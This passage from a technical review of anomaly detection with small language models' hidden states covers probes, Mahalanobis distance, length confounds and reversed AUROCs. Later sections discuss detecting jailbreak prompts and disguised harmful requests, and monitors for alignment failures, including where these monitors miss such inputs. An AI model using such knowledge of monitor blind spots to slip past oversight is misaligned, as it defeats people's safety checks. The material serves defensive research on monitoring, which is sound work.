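The order may depend more on difficulty than on the difference between form and meaning. "Mice was" breaks a rule that applies to thousands of verbs, while judging the sentence about the cup requires a particular fact about kitchen tools. If easy distinctions appear in earlier layers than hard ones, obvious violations of meaning should appear early too.

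Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found evidence of this. They compared four kinds of event:

- probable, such as chilling a drink using ice
- improbable, such as chilling it using snow
- impossible, such as chilling it using fire
- inconceivable, such as chilling it using yesterday.

For each pair of categories, they subtracted the hidden state at the full stop of one sentence from that of its partner and averaged the differences. They used the resulting direction to classify new pairs. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, inconceivable events separated from the rest in the earliest layers. The distinction between probable and impossible came next, then probable and improbable, and finally improbable and impossible. The distinctions also emerged in this order as models grew and as training progressed.

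This seems to conflict with the late semantic signals in RoBERTa and Phi-2, since a laughing plane and baked sunlight are inconceivable in much the same way. Different methods explain at least part of the discrepancy. Lepori and colleagues used labelled pairs to find the direction that separated the categories, whereas the Gaussian was fitted without labels and the Phi-2 classifier received only an average.

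Vocabulary may explain some of it too. "Yesterday" is an abstract noun, and "ice", "snow" and "fire" are not. An early layer could pass that information to the full stop without computing whether the thing named can chill a drink. Pairs that contain the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", rule out this explanation. The directions also worked on such pairs in models with at least 2 billion parameters. But Lepori and colleagues used the best layer for that test, so the result doesn't show that the earliest layers distinguish the two sentences.

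The results were much less clear below 2 billion parameters. In these models, the probability of the whole sentence separated probable from inconceivable events better than the learned direction did. Many small models fall into this range, so a signal found in a 3-billion-parameter model may be weak or missing in one with 500 million.

Sometimes the oddness depends on several sentences. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested Dutch models on short stories. In one, Megan eats a pear but not an apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The word "apple" is incoherent there, but the models assigned it a higher probability than when the story hadn't mentioned an apple before, so the earlier mention partly hid the contradiction.

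In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, most of the attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) that behaved differently between these two versions were in the second half of the layers. A linear probe on the last layer also distinguished the four versions of each story with 72 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent by chance. That figure is optimistic because it is the best result from 40 training rounds, chosen on a test set of only about 30 stories.

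### Individual features and the whole pattern

An informal 2026 online analysis of GPT-2 small suggests that form and meaning can also be visible in different parts of the same hidden state. It used a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features and 241 matched sets of short texts. Each set expressed much the same content in two or three forms, such as "2 + 2" and "two plus two".

The analysis first identified "specialist" features, which were strongly active on many texts in one category and few outside it. It then compared the top five specialists for different wordings of the same content. The measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of features two sets share divided by the number of distinct features across both. The average was 0.13, close to the 0.11 (1/9) that two sets of five score when they share one feature, so different wordings typically had about one of their top five specialists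 in common.

The specialists mostly followed form, but the full set of features grouped the texts by topic. The average cosine similarity was 0.50 between texts on the same topic in different forms and 0.14 between texts on different topics.

This is weak evidence about meaning. Some of the "topics" were styles, such as formal or conversational English, and different wordings of the same content often shared words. The threshold for a strongly active feature was somewhat arbitrary, and the author had little confidence that the result would hold for modern models. The result still suggests a risk for detectors that use only a few selective features, which may respond to notation even when the rest of the hidden state reflects the subject.

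A more formal study looked for features that respond specifically to bad grammar. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used six models, from a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and 13 kinds of grammatical error. They selected the SAE features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, switched them off, and measured how the probabilities of the sentences changed. If the features were dedicated error detectors, three things should happen:

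1. The ungrammatical sentences become more probable.
2. The grammatical ones hardly change.
3. The effect is larger on the ungrammatical sentences.

The first condition usually held, but the second often didn't, because switching off the features also affected normal sentences. All three conditions held with statistical significance in only one of the 78 combinations of model and error. Hardy and Padó conclude that information about errors is mixed with information about general fluency, although they note that the SAEs may have failed to isolate the right features.

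The models still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 74 to 80 percent of pairs. So a model can be sensitive to an error without having a feature that an operator could use to detect it.

### A clear signal lost among 768 directions

Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, so it can miss a difference that would be obvious along a single direction. For illustration, suppose a hidden state has 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 small and RoBERTa, and that for normal texts they are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that an implausible statement moves one coordinate by 3 standard deviations and leaves the other 767 unchanged.

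For a normal text, each coordinate adds 1 to the squared distance on average. The total averages 768, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or 39.2. The shift raises the average by 3² = 9, to 777, and the standard deviation to 39.6. The two groups therefore overlap almost completely, and the AUROC is approximately

Φ( 9 / √(39.2² + 39.6²) ) = Φ(0.16) ≈ 0.56

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A probe that uses only the shifted coordinate compares two groups whose means are 3 apart, each with a standard deviation of 1. Its AUROC is

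Φ( 3 / √2 ) = Φ(2.12) ≈ 0.98

Both detectors use the same hidden states. The probe does better because it learned from labelled examples which coordinate to use, while the distance also includes the random variation in the other 767 coordinates. With only nine coordinates, the same shift would give the distance an AUROC of about 0.86.

With 768 coordinates, the shift would have to be about 11 standard deviations for the distance to reach 0.98. Random characters may well move a hidden state that far, since they change every token, but one implausible word may not. A distance detector could catch the random characters and miss the implausible word at the same layer, even if the model had computed both differences.

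Real hidden states can make this worse, because their coordinates don't all vary equally. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out that the formula gives more weight to directions in which normal inputs vary little. The choice of reference set can therefore make form count for more than subject. Suppose the cookery questions cover many dishes but all have tidy formatting, so their standard deviation is 3 along a direction related to subject and 0.2 along one related to formatting. A tax question 3 units away along the subject direction adds (3 / 3)² = 1 to the squared distance, while a messy recipe question only 1 unit away along the formatting direction adds (1 / 0.2)² = 25.

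Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, observed this kind of dilution in an image classifier. Images from unfamiliar classes differed from normal ones in the 120 directions with the most variation. The two groups had similar distances in the remaining directions, which together contributed enough to the total to hide much of the difference. In a simulation where the groups differed in only one direction, the AUROC was 0.83.

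Their remedy was the original version of relative Mahalanobis distance, which takes the distance to the nearest class mean and subtracts the distance under the second Gaussian, fitted to all the normal inputs. Directions that don't distinguish the classes contribute about equally to both distances and cancel out. In the simulation, this raised the AUROC to 1.

It also worked on text, raising the AUROC on CLINC150's out-of-scope requests from 0.755 to 0.920 with hidden states from BERT without fine-tuning. Both detectors used the same hidden states and intent labels, so the first had failed to use information that was already there. After fine-tuning on the intents, the two distances did about equally well, at 0.979 and 0.976. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had removed much of the irrelevant variation.

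To use this version, the cookery company would need to label its questions by class or fit the second Gaussian to a broad sample of other text. With only one class, the two Gaussians would be the same and every score would be zero.

### Not computed, swamped or never represented

When a detector misses an anomaly in meaning, the model may not yet have computed the difference at that layer. It may have computed it, but other variation swamps it in the score. Or it may never represent the difference at all. A detector's own score can't tell these cases apart, because it may be near 0.5 in all of them. (It can even fall below 0.5 when the groups differ in length or spread.) A probe trained at each layer gives more information:

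| Explanation | Probe at the detector's layer | Probe at later layers | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet computed | Near chance | Well above chance | A later layer |
| Computed but swamped | Well above chance | Usually above chance | Labels, fewer directions or a relative distance |
| Never represented | Near chance | Near chance | More training or a different model |

The explanations can also apply together. In an early layer, a model may have computed that "yesterday" is an odd word in a sentence about drinks, but not yet whether fire can chill a drink. By a later layer it may have computed both, but only the first may be large enough to affect a distance.

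The evidence for swamping is strongest for topic, because subtracting the background recovered so much of the missing signal in BERT. For plausibility, Lepori and colleagues also tried the directions in which ordinary text varies most, found without using labels. These separated the categories less well than the learned directions did, as expected if swamping occurs. In the smallest models, some distinctions may be missing altogether. That would explain why the truth probe did so poorly in Llama 3.2 1B, although the probe might have missed information that a more complex classifier could have used.

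A bad result from one probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent. The model's own predictions offer a second check. Suppose probes fail at every layer. If a small model gives "74 °C" and "47 °C" about the same probability in a sentence about the safe cooking temperature for chicken, it probably hasn't learned the fact. If it gives "74 °C" a much higher probability, it has learned something relevant that the probes failed to detect.

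The check isn't conclusive either, because methods differ in what they detect. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to separate ordinary sentences from copies with inserted, deleted or shuffled tokens. The probe was better than sentence probability at recognising bad grammar but worse at recognising implausible statements.

A probe can also score well because it has learned vocabulary instead of the intended distinction. Li and Kim (2026) checked for this in several ways in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, a study of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe used only the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They compared it with probes trained on shuffled labels and tested it on kinds of error that it hadn't been trained on.

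Li and Kim also applied the same method one token before each error, where the two sentences may contain different words but neither is ungrammatical yet. Its accuracy there was within 3 percentage points of its accuracy with shuffled labels. At the end of the sentence, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were clearly separated in a wide range of models, and the separation carried over to many other kinds of error. Since Li and Kim used only the last layer, their results show that the information is present but not which layer it first appears in.

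For the egg in the freezer, a similar test would need pairs of plausible and implausible cooking questions, with each word appearing equally often in both kinds. For example, "freezer" would also have to appear in sensible questions about ice cream, and "boil" in ones about pasta. The company could then train a probe at each layer and test it on dishes and appliances that weren't in the training pairs. If the probe worked at layer 20 but not at layer 5, moving a layer-5 detector to layer 20 would be worth trying. If a distance detector at layer 20 still missed the freezer questions, the company would know the problem was the distance score rather than the model.

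## How can text length and group spread distort a detector's results?

A detector can give a text a high anomaly score just because the text is long, which can make the detector look far better than it is. It can also give a group of OOD texts low scores because they resemble one another. This can push the detector's AUROC below 0.5, which means that OOD texts tend to rank as more normal than in-distribution texts.

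For small models, the main evidence on both problems is Saghir's study of trajectory detectors. Most of it uses Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, and four other models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters mostly show the same pattern. There are four main tasks:

| Task | Normal texts | OOD texts | Average OOD length, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Ordinary messages to a chatbot | Toxic messages | 2.29 |
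| Jailbreak | Ordinary prompts | Prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules | 3.27 |
| HateSpeech | Ordinary tweets | Hateful tweets | 1.00 |
| Spam | Ordinary text messages | Spam | 2.34 |

The trajectory radius, the detector of most interest, is the Mahalanobis distance computed from nine numbers, most of which describe how hidden states turn between layers. Saghir chose the nine numbers using the development texts of these four tasks, then tested the detector on held-out texts from the same sources. He treated a higher score as more anomalous regardless of the results.

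### How length gets into a score

Some scores depend on length by definition. A sum over tokens usually grows as a text gets longer. The entropy of attention over t tokens can't exceed log t, so its maximum is 2.3 at the tenth token and 4.6 at the hundredth.

Text length can distort a detector's results even when the detector averages token vectors. If token vectors varied independently, an average of 40 of them would have half the standard deviation of an average of 10. Short texts would therefore scatter more widely around the reference mean and tend to look more anomalous.

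Input-D²H is the clearest case in the study. It treats tightly clustered token vectors as a sign of an anomaly. *D²HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had used such clustering to detect false answers, and clustering alone gave an AUROC of 0.74 on mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B.

Input-D²H detected spam and jailbreak prompts almost entirely by their length. Its AUROC on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the comparison was limited to normal and spam messages of similar length. On jailbreak prompts, the same restriction lowered it from 0.836 to 0.455.

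A single token with a very large vector could produce such an effect. Suppose all the tokens in a text have the same vector except one, which lies 100 units away. With 10 tokens, the average distance from their centre is 18. With 40 tokens it is 4.9, because the outlier is a smaller share of the text, so the longer text looks more tightly clustered and therefore more anomalous. Qwen3-0.6B produces such outliers. In the first version of the paper, since superseded, Saghir reported that the largest hidden state was about 14 times as long as the average one. However, nobody has shown that an outlier caused the effect in the spam messages.

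Length doesn't explain every good result. On the length-matched spam messages, Input-TV still scored 0.805, CED-1C 0.828 and the trajectory radius 0.848. Some detectors even did better after matching, which can happen when the score a detector gives a text falls with length and the OOD texts are longer.

The same problem appears in research on checking answers. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the number of tokens in a Llama model's answers predicted which were false, with an average AUROC of 0.671 across three sets of questions. eRank, a more elaborate method, reached 0.678.

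A score can also depend on length indirectly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the mathematical reasoning of Qwen3-8B, which is above the size limit for small models. The count predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.807, but this dropped to 0.474 after the researchers removed the part of the count that output length could predict.

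### When the labels depend on length too

The labels in a test can have the same length bias as the detector. Many studies of false answers label each answer automatically by its word overlap with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "74 °C" and a model replies "Chicken is safe at 74 °C when measured in the thickest part". The reply is correct, but only 2 of its 12 words match. A common measure of overlap gives it 0.29 out of 1, so a cutoff of 0.5 labels it false. If a detector flags the reply only because it gives long answers high scores, the test would still count the flag as correct.

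In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that a bias shared by the detector and the labels shifts AUROC systematically, whereas unrelated labelling errors only add noise and, at worst, pull it towards 0.5. In tests with four models and four datasets, where only the labelling method changed, scores based purely on length did well when word overlap decided the labels but came last when another language model judged the answers. The model's judgements also agreed with human raters better than word overlap did. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary and writing style could cause similar distortions that are harder to notice.

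### Comparing texts of the same length

Length matching removes most of the difference in length between the two groups. Saghir used this procedure:

1. Count the tokens in every test text and sort the texts into ten length ranges, or bins.
2. In each bin, keep equal numbers of normal and OOD texts by randomly discarding the surplus from the larger group.
3. Compute the AUROC on the remaining texts.
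4. Repeat the random selection with five different seeds and average the results.

If one bin holds 30 normal messages and 12 spam messages, 12 of each remain. If a bin holds only spam, none remain.

After matching, the OOD texts in each of the four tasks were on average 0.95 to 1.03 times as long as the normal ones. The number of bins made little difference. Varying it from 5 to 20 changed each development result for the trajectory radius by at most 0.021.

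Texts in the same bin can still differ in length. In a bin that covers 20 to 40 tokens, the normal texts could be mostly near 20 tokens and the OOD texts mostly near 40. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which compares answers within five length groups, warns that such groups don't isolate the causal effect of length. One way to check for remaining differences is to use length itself as the score on the matched texts. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), this check gave AUROCs of 0.500 to 0.530 for four models on two datasets, so little usable difference in length remained.

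Matching also changes which texts the test covers. In the development data, it kept 91 percent of the HateSpeech texts but only 43 percent of the Jailbreak texts and 30 percent of the Spam texts. Most of the discarded spam messages had lengths that are rare among normal messages, and the detector may do better or worse on them. The trajectory radius's matched score of 0.848 therefore applies only to spam of roughly the same length as normal messages.

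The unmatched AUROC is still useful if spam really is longer than ordinary messages, because it measures how well a filter that responds to length catches spam. But a company that only needs such a filter could count tokens instead of using hidden states, and spammers could evade it by writing shorter messages.

### Useful features and a backward ranking

The trajectory radius had a different problem on HateSpeech, where it tended to rank hateful tweets as more normal than ordinary ones. On matched, held-out tweets, its AUROC was 0.444, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.405 to 0.492. Length can't account for much of this, because normal and hateful tweets had about the same average length before matching.

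The nine numbers still contained useful information, because a linear classifier trained on them with labelled examples of both groups scored 0.644. ToxicChat showed the same contrast, although its held-out result for the radius, 0.457, was less certain because the confidence interval included 0.5.

The classifier could learn from its labels the direction in which hateful tweets tend to differ from normal ones, but the distance score was based only on normal tweets. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* found a related gap in image models. One version of a model showed larger differences between normal and OOD images along many directions than another version did, but it was no better at detecting OOD images.

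### Distance depends on centre and spread

To see how a distance can rank two groups backwards, take a single coordinate x. Let μ be its mean in the reference set, and let m and s² be its mean and variance in some group of new texts. The deviation from the reference has two parts:

x − μ = (x − m) + (m − μ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (x − m)², (m − μ)² and a cross term, 2(x − m)(m − μ). The cross term averages zero over the group, because x − m does. The average of the first term is the variance, so

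average of (x − μ)² = (m − μ)² + s²

A group's average squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of its centre from that mean plus the group's spread. An OOD group with an unusual centre can therefore still lie closer to the reference mean on average than in-distribution text does, if its spread is small enough.

Suppose a feature x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on normal texts, and a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3 on OOD texts. The average squared distance from the normal mean is 0 + 1 = 1 for normal texts and 0.36 + 0.3 = 0.66 for OOD texts, so a detector that uses this distance as its score rates the OOD texts as less anomalous on average. If x follows a bell curve in both groups, the detector's AUROC is about 0.46. A classifier that has learned from labels that OOD texts tend to have larger values of x can use x itself as the score, which gives an AUROC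 of about 0.70 on the same texts.

With several coordinates, the same calculation for Mahalanobis distance gives

average D² = (m − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹S)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference set, S is the covariance matrix of the new group, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For normal texts, m = μ and S = Σ, so the centre term is zero and the spread term equals the number of coordinates, which is 9 for the trajectory radius. An OOD group with a centre term of 2 and a spread term of 5 averages 7, below the 9 for normal texts, so it appears more normal than they do.

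Saghir found this combination in the reversed tasks, where the OOD group's centre was farther out but its spread was tighter. One plausible reason is that ordinary tweets vary widely, whereas hateful tweets may have more in common with one another. The dilution described earlier for a hidden state with 768 coordinates would only pull an AUROC towards 0.5, while a tight spread can push it below 0.5.

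The averages don't determine the AUROC, however, because it depends on how individual texts compare. Suppose three normal texts have squared distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5, and three OOD texts have 0.6, 0.65 and 0.73. The averages are again 1 and 0.66, but the OOD text has the larger distance in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. The normal text at 2.5 raises its group's average but doesn't affect the comparisons involving the other two normal texts.

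### An older example from images

Image researchers had already found this kind of reversal. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model to estimate the probability of small photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They measured probability in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. New photographs of the same kind averaged 3.46 bits. Photographs of house numbers, which the model had never been trained on, averaged 2.39, so the model rated them as more probable. Averaging five separately trained models gave almost the same result.

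The pixel values of the two datasets had similar means, but those of the house numbers varied less. Nalisnick and colleagues describe the house numbers as sitting inside the other dataset. As the explanation predicts, a model trained on house numbers didn't make the opposite mistake. The researchers could also raise the probability of either kind of image by making it greyer, which moves every pixel closer to the middle of the range. The hateful tweets differ from the house numbers in that their centre had also moved.

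### Changing only the spread

Saghir tested the explanation by giving the OOD texts' nine-number descriptions the same spread as those of the normal texts, without moving their centre. In the one-coordinate example, this would raise the OOD average from 0.66 to 1.36 and the AUROC from 0.46 to about 0.55.

Equalising the spread changed the rankings, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The formula allows for both. If an OOD group is more varied than the normal texts, its extra spread raises its scores, so removing that spread makes the group harder to detect. Equalising requires knowing which texts are OOD, so it can serve as an experiment but not as a remedy.

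A detector can also flag texts unusually close to the reference mean, as well as those unusually far from it. Saghir tried this by estimating how common each distance was among normal texts and scoring rare distances as anomalous. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments in which the toxic ones counted as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.468 to 0.502, which is still chance. It fell from 0.748 to 0.666 on Jailbreak and from 0.831 to 0.691 on Spam. The baselines differ from the figures given elsewhere, by about 0.1 on Jailbreak, because this experiment used half the reference texts and, for Jailbreak and Spam, a different selection of features.

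### Why reversing the score isn't a cure

Reversing a detector's score turns an AUROC of 0.444 into 0.556. The first version of the paper seems to have benefited from this. It reported AUROCs of 0.580 on ToxicChat and 0.605 on HateSpeech for the trajectory detector, while the current version reports 0.420 and 0.395 on the same development tasks. The two figures for each task add up to exactly 1, as they would if the first version used whichever direction worked better. With the direction fixed, the average over the four tasks drops from 0.721 to 0.628.

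The right direction depends on which kind of OOD text arrives, so an operator can't choose it this way. In one comparison on length-matched texts, the distance to the nearest reference texts scored 0.925 on Spam but 0.336 on ToxicChat. Reversing the distance score would help detect toxic messages but let almost all the spam through. Perplexity had the opposite problem, scoring 0.298 on Spam and 0.591 on ToxicChat.

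In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) found the same instability in images. Using ten-class datasets, they treated each class in turn as OOD and the other nine as normal, and ran three standard detectors. With the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, 43 percent of the AUROCs were below 0.5, compared with 3 percent for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of simple clothing pictures.

Ascárate and colleagues also propose a way to anticipate the problem by computing, for each image, the share of its nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. This share averaged 0.76 for CIFAR-10 and 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST. When classes overlap as much as they do in CIFAR-10, many OOD images lie in regions full of normal ones, and whether they score high or low varies with the class. They therefore argue that a stronger detector doesn't solve the problem by getting above 0.5 on a particular labelled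 test, since nobody knows in deployment which class the next anomaly will come from.

### Where the reversal appeared and where it didn't

The reversals on ToxicChat and HateSpeech were stable on the development data. Over 100 new random draws of the reference and OOD texts, the middle 95 percent of AUROCs ran from 0.378 to 0.492 on ToxicChat and from 0.367 to 0.460 on HateSpeech. Using all 21 candidate features instead of the selected nine gave AUROCs of 0.411 and 0.431. Changing how the distance weighted different directions didn't bring either task's AUROC up to 0.5.

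Saghir then froze the features and the score direction and tried two new sources. On the Civil Comments test set, the radius scored 0.467 (confidence interval 0.447 to 0.488). Length alone scored 0.501 on the matched comments, so a leftover effect of length doesn't explain the result. A separate validation set gave an inconclusive 0.478. On tweets, with ironic ones treated as OOD, the radius scored 0.435. Irony isn't a form of toxicity, so the reversal isn't limited to offensive text.

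The reversal did not occur on Spam, where the radius scored 0.848 on the development texts and 0.742 on the held-out ones. The radius also scored above 0.5 on jailbreak prompts, at 0.850 and 0.657, but the second figure is very uncertain. Matching left only 18 held-out texts of each kind, and the confidence interval ran from 0.488 to 0.853. The result also depended on how distance was calculated. A version that adjusted for each feature's variance but ignored correlations between features scored 0.421.

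Changes of topic or intent didn't produce a reversal either, but the radius barely detected most of them. On six datasets matched by word count, its scores ranged from 0.504 for out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 to 0.681 for sports stories against world news.

### What a fair test should control for

These results suggest several requirements for a test of any detector that uses a small model's internal activity:

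- Match the lengths of normal and OOD texts, and report the AUROC before and after. The report should also give the AUROC of length alone on the matched texts and say how many texts remain, since 18 of each kind can't support a firm conclusion.
- Match the vocabulary and phrasing as far as possible. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests had learned typical instruction phrasing and trigger words, and were poor at separating malicious from harmless text once the researchers controlled for these patterns. Where close matching isn't possible, a detector that only counts words provides a baseline, much as surface features did for true and false answers in TruthfulQA.
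- Fix the direction of the score before looking at any test labels, and report an AUROC below 0.5 as it stands. If a labelled classifier does well on the same features, its result belongs in a separate column, because it shows that the groups differ and not that the detector ranks them correctly.
- Test on sources that played no part in designing the detector. Held-out texts from the same source are a weaker check, though even they lowered the trajectory radius on Spam by about 0.1.
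- Give a separate result for each kind of shift. The trajectory radius averaged 0.628 on the four development tasks, which suggests a weak but usable detector. In fact it did well on two of them and ranked the other two backwards.

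## Do larger models or combined detectors close the gap?

Larger models are usually better at detecting unfamiliar topics, and combined detectors catch some failures that a single detector misses. Neither has much improved the detection of texts that are worded normally and are faulty only in their content.

### What a larger model adds

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compared BERT with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, without fine-tuning any of them. They averaged each text's token vectors and tried two detectors, one of which was plain Mahalanobis distance. Both were fitted to normal texts without labels.

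The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small extra network on the reference vectors. At any point z, the network estimates s(z), the direction and rate of the steepest rise in the log density of normal vectors. The detector then computes

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ(z) measures how sharply the log density curves at that point. If the normal vectors follow a standard bell curve in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T is the squared length of z divided by d. This is close to 1 for most normal vectors. ReSCOPED flags values of T that are rare among normal texts, whether high or low. A vector exactly at the mean would have T = 0 and look anomalous, although its Mahalanobis distance is the lowest possible.

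The AUROCs were:

| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

SST is a far-OOD test that compares film-review sentences with texts from other collections. Model size made little difference to detection with Mahalanobis distance on this test, and the much smaller BERT did best. Larger models did improve detection on CLINC150, a near-OOD test whose out-of-scope requests are closer to the in-scope ones.

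An AUROC of 0.903 still means that about one in ten pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is ranked wrongly. A better distance measure can also improve detection more than a larger model does. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the background variation, had already reached 0.920 on CLINC150 with BERT, although it used intent labels.

Barkley and colleagues found larger gains with images. On two difficult near-OOD tests, the Mahalanobis distance detector's average score rose from 0.707 with the smallest version of the image model DINOv3 to 0.887 with the largest. ReSCOPED's average rose from 0.614 to 0.882. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models improve, but they compared only two detectors.

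Larger models don't improve every detection method. Shaheen and Mendelson's feature transitions detected unfamiliar news topics less well in Gemma 2 9B than in Gemma 2 2B. Size may matter more for facts, since a truth probe that barely worked in Llama 3.2 1B did well in the 3B version. But that probe used labels, and neither of the text tests here included true and false statements.

### Learning what typical prompts look like

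A different encoder might help more than a bigger model. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built T3, a detector, on three sentence encoders. T3 learns only from safe prompts and flags anything atypical as a possible threat.

For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every text, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours. It then computes four measures for a new text:

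- whether the text lies inside any reference text's ball
- how many reference balls contain it
- whether its own ball contains any reference text
- what share of the reference texts its own ball contains.

With three encoders this gives twelve numbers, and a standard anomaly detector fitted to safe prompts turns them into a score.

On six sets of toxic or hateful text, the better version of T3 had AUROCs of 0.963 to 0.994, while Mahalanobis distance with one of the encoders scored 0.623 to 0.726. However, the safe texts were instructions written for chatbots and many of the harmful ones were tweets or online comments, so a detector could have scored well by recognising tweets rather than hate. T3 also did about equally well on toxic prompts in 14 languages after learning from English, possibly in part because foreign-language text looked atypical.

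OR-Bench is a fairer test because it contains both toxic prompts and safe prompts on sensitive subjects. T3 scored 0.934 on it, and a Gaussian mixture, an older method, scored 0.753. When the threshold accepted 95 percent of safe prompts, T3 missed 25.17 percent of the toxic ones. Ganguly and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but the figure matches 151 of the 600 toxic prompts and doesn't match any whole number of the 1,500 safe ones.

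T3 was less consistent on prompts designed to get harmful answers. It scored 0.958 on AdvBench, but 0.608 on BeaverTails and 0.580 on XSTest. Mahalanobis distance fell below 0.5 on five of the six attack sets, another case of anomalous texts looking more normal than normal ones.

The test most similar to detecting a misleading answer used pairs of chatbot replies to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one they rejected. No method did significantly better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame the reference set, because many preferred replies contained profanity. But the two replies in a pair were also very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Replies that give 74 °C and 47 °C as the safe temperature for chicken would probably be at least as similar.

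T3 did better on 46 harmful requests disguised as questions from students, with an AUROC of 0.98. This suggests its encoders represented more than the polite wording, although the disguised requests may have shared a recognisable style.

Another problem is that a new text's own ball depends on the other new texts that T3 scores with it. Suppose an unusual text lies at 5 on some scale, the nearest reference text is at 2.5, and k is 1. If the nearest other new text is a similar unusual one at 5.5, the ball has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference text, so the text looks anomalous. If it is instead an ordinary question at 2, the radius is 3 and the ball contains a reference text, so the same unusual text looks more normal.

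These batch measures account for much of T3's success. Without them, its miss rate on four benchmarks rose from 0.1–1.6 percent to 21–35 percent. An assistant on one person's phone receives one question at a time, so it would have to work without these measures or compare each question with stored questions.

### Scoring the prompt together with the reply

In *PROOD*, Tint (2025) proposes using the model's reply as extra evidence about the prompt. One of his examples is "How can I kill a child", which could be a violent request or a question about stopping a computer process. A reply about operating systems would show how the model had interpreted it.

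PROOD works as follows:

1. The operator names a problem, such as "harmful or illegal".
2. A Llama 3 model above the size limit for small models writes 200 prompts that match the description, 200 that don't, and a reply to each.
3. An encoder turns each prompt and each reply into a vector, and PROOD joins the two vectors end to end.
4. PROOD fits one Gaussian to the matching pairs and another to the rest. It scores a new pair by the log of the ratio of its two probabilities.

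The Gaussians include only the correlations between the same coordinate in the prompt and the reply. A pair can therefore be unusual even when its prompt and reply are each normal, like the point (1, −1) in the earlier example of Mahalanobis distance. Including every correlation gave an F1 of zero, because a few hundred pairs were far too few to estimate them all.

On AdvBench's attack prompts, PROOD, which used both prompts and replies, reached an F1 of 0.934. COOD, an existing detector that used only the prompts, reached 0.871. Tint suggests that the replies helped because junk text disguised only the prompts. On questions that need live data or outside tools, PROOD scored 0.987 and COOD scored 0.943.

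Tint didn't test PROOD on prompts alone, so part of PROOD's advantage may come from its different scoring formula. The closest comparison is a variant that scored 0.922 on AdvBench and 0.958 on the questions that need tools. This variant seems to apply COOD's formula to the prompt–reply pairs. If it does, adding the reply helped on both tests, but much more on the disguised prompts.

The reply can also provide a surface cue. Models often refuse requests in stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", which a detector could learn to recognise. This might be enough to catch harmful prompts, but it would not help catch a false answer that the model gives confidently.

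None of Tint's benchmarks compared true and false replies to the same question. To detect false cooking advice with PROOD, the company would have to name that problem in advance and generate convincing examples of it. The wrong temperature would also have to change the reply's vector enough to affect the score.

### Adding anomaly detectors to a safety classifier

Another approach is to combine an anomaly detector with a classifier trained on known problems. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called MOOD. Existing safety classifiers were trained on so many examples that it is hard to find failures absent from their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier on 85,164 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested it on those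 seven.

They added an anomaly score to the classifier's score:

S(x) = S_classifier(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

They chose the largest weight λ that didn't reduce detection of familiar failures, so they didn't use the new failures to choose it. The anomaly score came from Mahalanobis distance, perplexity, or the average of both after rescaling. The threshold flagged 1 percent of familiar safe conversations.

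The table shows recall, the percentage of failures caught, for Gemma 2 9B, which is above the size limit for small models:

| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis | With both |
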